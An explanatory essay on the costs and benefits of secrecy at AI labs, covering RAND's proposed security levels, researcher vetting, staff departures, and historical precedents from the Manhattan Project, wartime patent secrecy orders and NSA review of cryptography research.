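Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at levels 1 and 2. Level 3 would be noticeable, though defence contractors already work under similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab operates, with a ban on remote work at the top level and possibly living quarters on site. They think the level 5 rule against belonging to two sensitive compartments would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

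RAND's experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive, but they did not agree on whether the measures were worth it. That depends largely on how long a lab's secrets would stay secret. Years of disruption are hard to justify to protect a method that rivals will discover in four months, but easier to justify if the lab expects to find something much more valuable. Such a lab would have to start preparing years before the discovery.

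An AI assistant that can search all of a lab's code is useful because it can connect work from different teams, which is what compartments are supposed to prevent. A lab could run a separate copy in each compartment, but then the assistant couldn't tell a team that another team had already tried the same idea. This restriction will hinder research more as AI does more of the work.

Publication limits may also make it harder to keep staff. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 of these staff for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have made the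 lab less attractive to people who care about research.

Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The leavers' destinations also suggest that publication was not the main reason. Over the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined companies that also keep their most valuable methods secret. Anthropic had restricted internal access to its methods since at least 2023, yet in 2025 it hired 22 people for every one who left.

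Still, some researchers probably do leave because they can't publish, and they take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them. A lab that withholds a paper to keep an idea from a competitor may lose the idea to that competitor anyway when the paper's author resigns.

### Vetting and foreign-born researchers

Need-to-know rules require a lab to decide whom it trusts, and stricter security makes it harder for people with ties abroad to gain that trust. At level 3, RAND recommends background checks for new staff in sensitive roles. At level 4, people who know the most sensitive methods have to report relationships that might create a conflict of interest or expose them to pressure, and get approval for foreign travel. A researcher with parents in Shanghai might need permission to visit them, unlike a colleague whose parents live in Ohio.

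At level 5, a lab would restrict certain methods to people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, and wouldn't routinely share them with foreign staff. American security clearances go almost entirely to citizens, so this would exclude many permanent residents who have worked at AI labs for years. Many of those excluded would be Chinese, but others would be Indian, Canadian or European.

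They wouldn't necessarily lose their jobs, because the restriction covers only specific methods. But they couldn't work on the lab's most important projects, and an ambitious researcher might not stay long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how many would leave or how much that would slow the research.

The security benefit of excluding foreign staff depends on whether they are more likely to leak than citizens. If they aren't, removing four foreigners from a ten-person team reduces the risk no more than removing any other four people. They may be more likely to leak, because a government can threaten relatives who live within its reach. But some citizens have such relatives too, and many foreign researchers come from friendly countries. A lab can account for this pressure by checking each person's circumstances instead of excluding people by nationality.

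OpenAI strengthened its vetting in 2025, but it hasn't published figures on how this affected foreign applicants. China has reportedly advised AI specialists to avoid visiting the United States and allied countries unless they have to, according to The Decoder. An American lab that makes Chinese researchers feel unwelcome may find it hard to win them back, because some who go home may not be free to leave again.

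## What earlier secrecy regimes achieved and cost

Scientists and governments used similar rules long before AI labs existed. American physicists kept their work on nuclear fission secret in 1940, the US Army built the atomic bomb under need-to-know rules, and the Patent Office ordered thousands of wartime inventors to keep their inventions secret. In the late 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) worried about published research on codes. Many of the records are now open, so historians can judge the value of this secrecy better than anyone can yet judge the value of OpenAI's.

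### Szilard's campaign

Fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, releases energy. If it also releases neutrons, they can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Scientists in Germany discovered fission at the end of 1938 and published their findings, so the basic fact was never secret.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep further results on fission secret. He had suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In early 1939 the urgent question was whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), found that only two groups were doing the right experiment to answer it: one at Columbia University that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi, and Frédéric Joliot's team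 in Paris. By mid-March both knew that fission released neutrons.

Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but delay printing them and share copies with friendly laboratories. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a rival American group, but Joliot refused. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and thought he might lose funding if others published first. A news report had also misled him into thinking Americans had already announced his result.

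In April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, the paper led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began supporting nuclear research. This is good evidence that a publication can help even a rival with excellent scientists, by convincing its government to fund the work.

American physicists accepted secrecy in June 1940, as France was falling. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, acting without any government order, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which held back the sensitive ones. Szilard had already persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for bombs, later called plutonium. But the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had much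 the same idea that July, about two months after Turner.

The halt in publication also hinted at the secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

Breit had advantages that AI labs lack. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, the authors feared the same enemy, and none of them had a product to sell. An AI company can order its own staff not to publish, but it can't stop DeepSeek from publishing the same method. Any AI start-up would also recognize Joliot's worries about funding and being second.

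### Fermi's graphite and Bothe's mistake

The best-known argument for secrecy from this period concerns the moderator, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor, without absorbing many of them, so that they split more uranium. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague also asked.

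In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons for graphite to work in a reactor. In the usual account, which *Piles of piles* (2020) repeats, his error led Germany to drop graphite and depend on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos disrupted the supply. Aschenbrenner concludes in *Situational Awareness* that Fermi's silence about his own graphite result doomed the German project. Weart said only that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the war.

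Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, blamed Bothe after the war. But *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who thought Bothe had measured correctly. Bothe's graphite contained impurities in amounts too small to detect chemically but large enough to make it unusable in a reactor.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) returns to the German reports to correct the wartime measurements. Both sides had used the same wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures about 20% too high. The table gives absorption in millibarns, a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron. The last column gives the amount of boron, a strong absorber, that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities combined.

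| Material | Absorption as measured | Absorption corrected | Impurities, as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Siemens graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Early American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American reactor graphite (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

Bothe mistakenly blamed carbon for much of the neutron absorption that boron had caused. He burned a sample and tested the ash, not knowing that boron escapes during burning. Fermi had done the same test two weeks earlier and was just as puzzled by the missing boron.

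However, the Germans found the problem themselves. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. In a February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the impurities but still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. *An Early History of Heavy Water* says instead that German scientists had worked out further refining steps but the army wouldn't pay to try them. In both accounts, Germany gave up on graphite knowing that impurities were part of the problem.

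Park and colleagues think Germany's choice to give up on graphite was rational. The purest graphite came from petroleum coke, and Siemens could no longer import it from America after January 1940. Germany was also short of coke for making steel. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, until they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania. They then got the government to prioritize their order for about 250 tons of graphite over other war production.

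If Fermi had published, the Germans might have looked harder for pure graphite in 1940, when it would have been easier to get. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that he could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite that year. But that would not have been enough for a reactor, so Fermi's secrecy probably made little difference.

The secrecy around Fermi's result may have misled allies more than it misled the Germans. The French physicists who escaped to Britain also favoured heavy water, and the British followed their lead. Weart thinks Fermi's result could have led them to a different approach. The Germans' own secrecy may have hurt them as well. Their army distributed research reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's findings directly.

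Hiding a fact from a rival achieves little if the rival lacks the materials to use it. A Chinese AI lab is better equipped than wartime Germany was, because it already has many of the chips, data and engineers it needs to try a new training method. Withholding such a method could therefore matter more than withholding Fermi's graphite measurement did, at least until the lab finds the method itself.

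### The spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, became a model for later secret programmes. Its security staff opened letters and listened to phone calls, and most workers knew little beyond their own jobs. Even so, investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Project officials wrote in 1944 that they had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, 2014).

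Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, now names four spies on its wartime staff: Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. The public didn't learn about Seborer until 2019. In *Why spy?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that the Manhattan Project's security forces did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. American and British investigators identified Fuchs in 1949, after code-breakers had read Soviet cables.

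Spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's workforce but passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*, an essay based on histories of the project. Two of the spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both described the implosion bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium until it starts a chain reaction. Getting the design from two people made the Soviets more confident that it wasn't a trick.

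Compartmentalization could not keep the bomb design from Fuchs, because he was one of the theoretical physicists working on it. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had insisted that its scientists be able to discuss one another's work, since they couldn't solve the hardest problems otherwise. An AI lab likewise can't keep a major new method from the dozens of people who develop it.

Estimates of how much time the spies saved vary:

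- David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, thinks the country could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying. It tested its first in August 1949, so the spies saved about two or three years.
- Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
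- Flerov, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, later said the spies had saved one or two years at most (Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017)).
- The historian Michael Gordin doubts that they saved any time, because the Soviets checked everything so laboriously. He agrees that they removed a lot of uncertainty.

Wellerstein considers it hard to quantify how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme, because Soviet scientists redid the work independently. Most of these estimates fall between one and three years, though none comes from a detailed model. That would be a large saving, since the full-scale programme took only four years.

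The Soviets could have used the stolen information about the atomic bomb sooner. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected it was a trap to make them waste money, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, couldn't tell his colleagues about the spying, so he presented stolen ideas in meetings as his own. Stalin gave Kurchatov whatever he asked for only after the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Using the bomb revealed that it worked, which was the most important fact about it, much as OpenAI's release of o1 showed competitors that reasoning models were worth building.

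Five days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. Officials thought that the public deserved an explanation and that the Soviets could easily get most of the information anyway. They also wanted to make clear what former employees could and couldn't discuss. The report left out many technical details, but the Soviets used it as a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of engineers. The historian Michael Gordin thinks the officials who opposed publishing it were more right than wrong.

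The Soviet Union had exceptionally well-placed spies and still benefited considerably from a published report, because it could give the report to everybody. This counts against the critics' claim that spying makes it pointless to withhold papers.

The comparison has limits, because stolen designs did not give the Soviets plutonium. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, and many of them were prisoners. Chinese AI labs are short of chips, but they sell to many customers, so they have more ways to pay for catching up than a bomb programme with one buyer.

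Spies at AI companies would probably have different motives from those in the Manhattan Project, most of whom were communists who risked execution or decades in prison. *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* argues that money would matter more at a private company, where penalties are lower. An AI researcher can also change employers lawfully, unlike a wartime physicist, who couldn't resign and join a Soviet laboratory.

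The American hunt for spies continued after the war and could backfire. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, over unproven allegations, and he went on to build missiles for China.

### What wartime patent secrecy did to inventors

Fission was unusual because governments wanted it for an enormously powerful weapon. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross studied a much wider range of inventions. In July 1940, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Examiners forwarded sensitive applications to experts from four agencies, and one agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 they risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if they disobeyed.

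The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. They covered radar and codes but also synthetic rubber, fuel production and other things that companies wanted to sell. In November 1945, the office cancelled nearly all of them at once.

That date gave Gross a way to measure the effects of secrecy. He compared inventions that had been secret for years with others that had been secret for only months because their inventors applied late in the war. Simply comparing secret patents with public ones would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret. He also compared each group with public patents of the same type and year. As a further check, he looked at applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret.

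To test whether the orders kept inventions hidden, he tracked 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, looking for them in other patents and in books. Words from secret patents became much more common than words from public ones, but only after 1945. The inventions seem to have stayed out of print until the government lifted the orders. Other wartime restrictions ended at about the same time, though, so the patent orders may not be the only reason the inventions stayed hidden.

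The study can't show whether the orders kept inventions from spies, because a Soviet agent who copied a radar design would not have published it in a book.

The patent secrecy orders seem to have discouraged invention. Companies that had more of their patents made secret in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thinks many cut back on research, because the orders had less effect on large firms, which can switch to trade secrets more easily.

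The orders also slowed inventors who might have built on the hidden work. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which had been secret much longer. The difference came mainly from inventions made in the first few years and then faded. Other inventors did eventually use the hidden ideas, but late.

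Gross found no such loss for firms with government research contracts, which could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers and other trusted firms. This is some evidence that controlled sharing can prevent part of the losses that secrecy causes. AI labs could similarly give trusted universities or companies access to methods the labs don't want to publish.

Secrecy orders kept products off the market as well. Gross searched catalogues from Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials hadn't reviewed appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of those from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

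AI companies mostly avoid this last cost. Google can sell access to a model without revealing how it trained it, while a firm under a secrecy order often couldn't sell its invention at all. Labs also choose what to withhold, so they keep methods secret when they expect to benefit. But secrecy still harms other inventors, because a start-up can't improve a method it has never seen. A law against publishing AI methods, which Barnett and Scher raise as a possibility, would be more like the wartime orders and might also hurt small firms most.

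### Codes, the NSA and a voluntary review

Cryptography is a closer match for AI, since companies wanted it and university researchers could advance it with little equipment. The NSA faced little competition in American research on codes until the mid-1970s. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The next year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do it.

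In July 1977, an NSA employee wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, to warn that presenting cryptography research at international meetings could break the law on arms exports. The agency said he had acted as a private citizen. That autumn, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two of his students' papers himself, because the university's lawyer thought the students had less legal protection than he did. The next year, the Patent Office put secrecy orders on a university professor's cipher device and a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. It withdrew both orders within months, after a public outcry.

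Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then sought a compromise. In 1981, a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. One member, George Davida, dissented because he saw no need for restraints on research. He was the professor whose cipher device the Patent Office had tried to keep secret.

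The NSA asked for changes to few of the papers it reviewed, and the scheme did not stop the field from growing. The public gained a great deal from public-key cryptography, which now protects online shopping and banking. But it probably also made some foreign messages harder for the NSA to read, so the agency's worries were reasonable.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. In 1973 one of them, Clifford Cocks, found essentially the method now known as RSA. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, but a team at MIT found the method independently within four years of Cocks.

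In 1974, researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics didn't publish it until about 1990. So a private company can keep a valuable method secret for about 15 years, even though its staff are free to leave. But few people outside governments worked on ciphers in the 1970s, and IBM didn't sell a product that revealed the technique. AI labs, by contrast, have thousands of competitors looking for similar methods and millions of customers who can see the results.

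A voluntary review would be less useful for AI labs than it was for universities, because the labs already decide what to publish. It might help academics who don't know whether a result is dangerous. But the NSA employed some of the world's best cryptographers, while much AI expertise is at companies that would gain from seeing a competitor's paper early.

### "Security by accomplishment"

The dispute soon spread beyond cryptography. In August 1982 the Defense Department intervened in an optical engineering conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew more than 100 papers. The next month, a National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*.

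The panel included people with experience of defence work and heard classified evidence from the intelligence agencies. It found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. Much more came through spying and through legal and illegal purchases of equipment. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead through faster research, to security through secrecy. It thought broad controls would slow American science more than they would slow the Soviet Union.

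The panel didn't want to publish everything. It supported classifying work with clear military importance, and proposed limited restrictions on a small grey area of research that met all of these conditions:

- The field was moving quickly, and results could soon be put to use.
- The work had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
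- The United States was the only source, or other friendly countries that had the information protected it equally well.

A major new AI training method would easily meet the first condition and might meet the second and third. The last condition is harder, because Chinese labs develop good methods and often publish them. A method that only one American lab knows could meet it, but only until somebody else discovers the method.

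The 1982 panel's finding that open academic research leaked very little military technology is less useful today because it concerned a different kind of science. The most valuable AI methods now come from companies, where a single paper might describe something a competitor could use within weeks. The argument for staying ahead through research still applies.

President Reagan adopted much of the panel's approach in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive says that federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If the government needs to control such research for national security, it should do so by classifying the research. Existing laws, such as those on exports, still apply. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

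NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A frontier lab that keeps a training method secret therefore doesn't violate it. The directive mostly protects researchers such as a federally funded university professor who finds a cheaper way to train models. Officials who wanted to keep that discovery from China would normally have to classify the work, which could shut out the professor's foreign students and many colleagues. But NSDD-189 is a presidential policy rather than a law, so a future president could replace it without Congress's approval.
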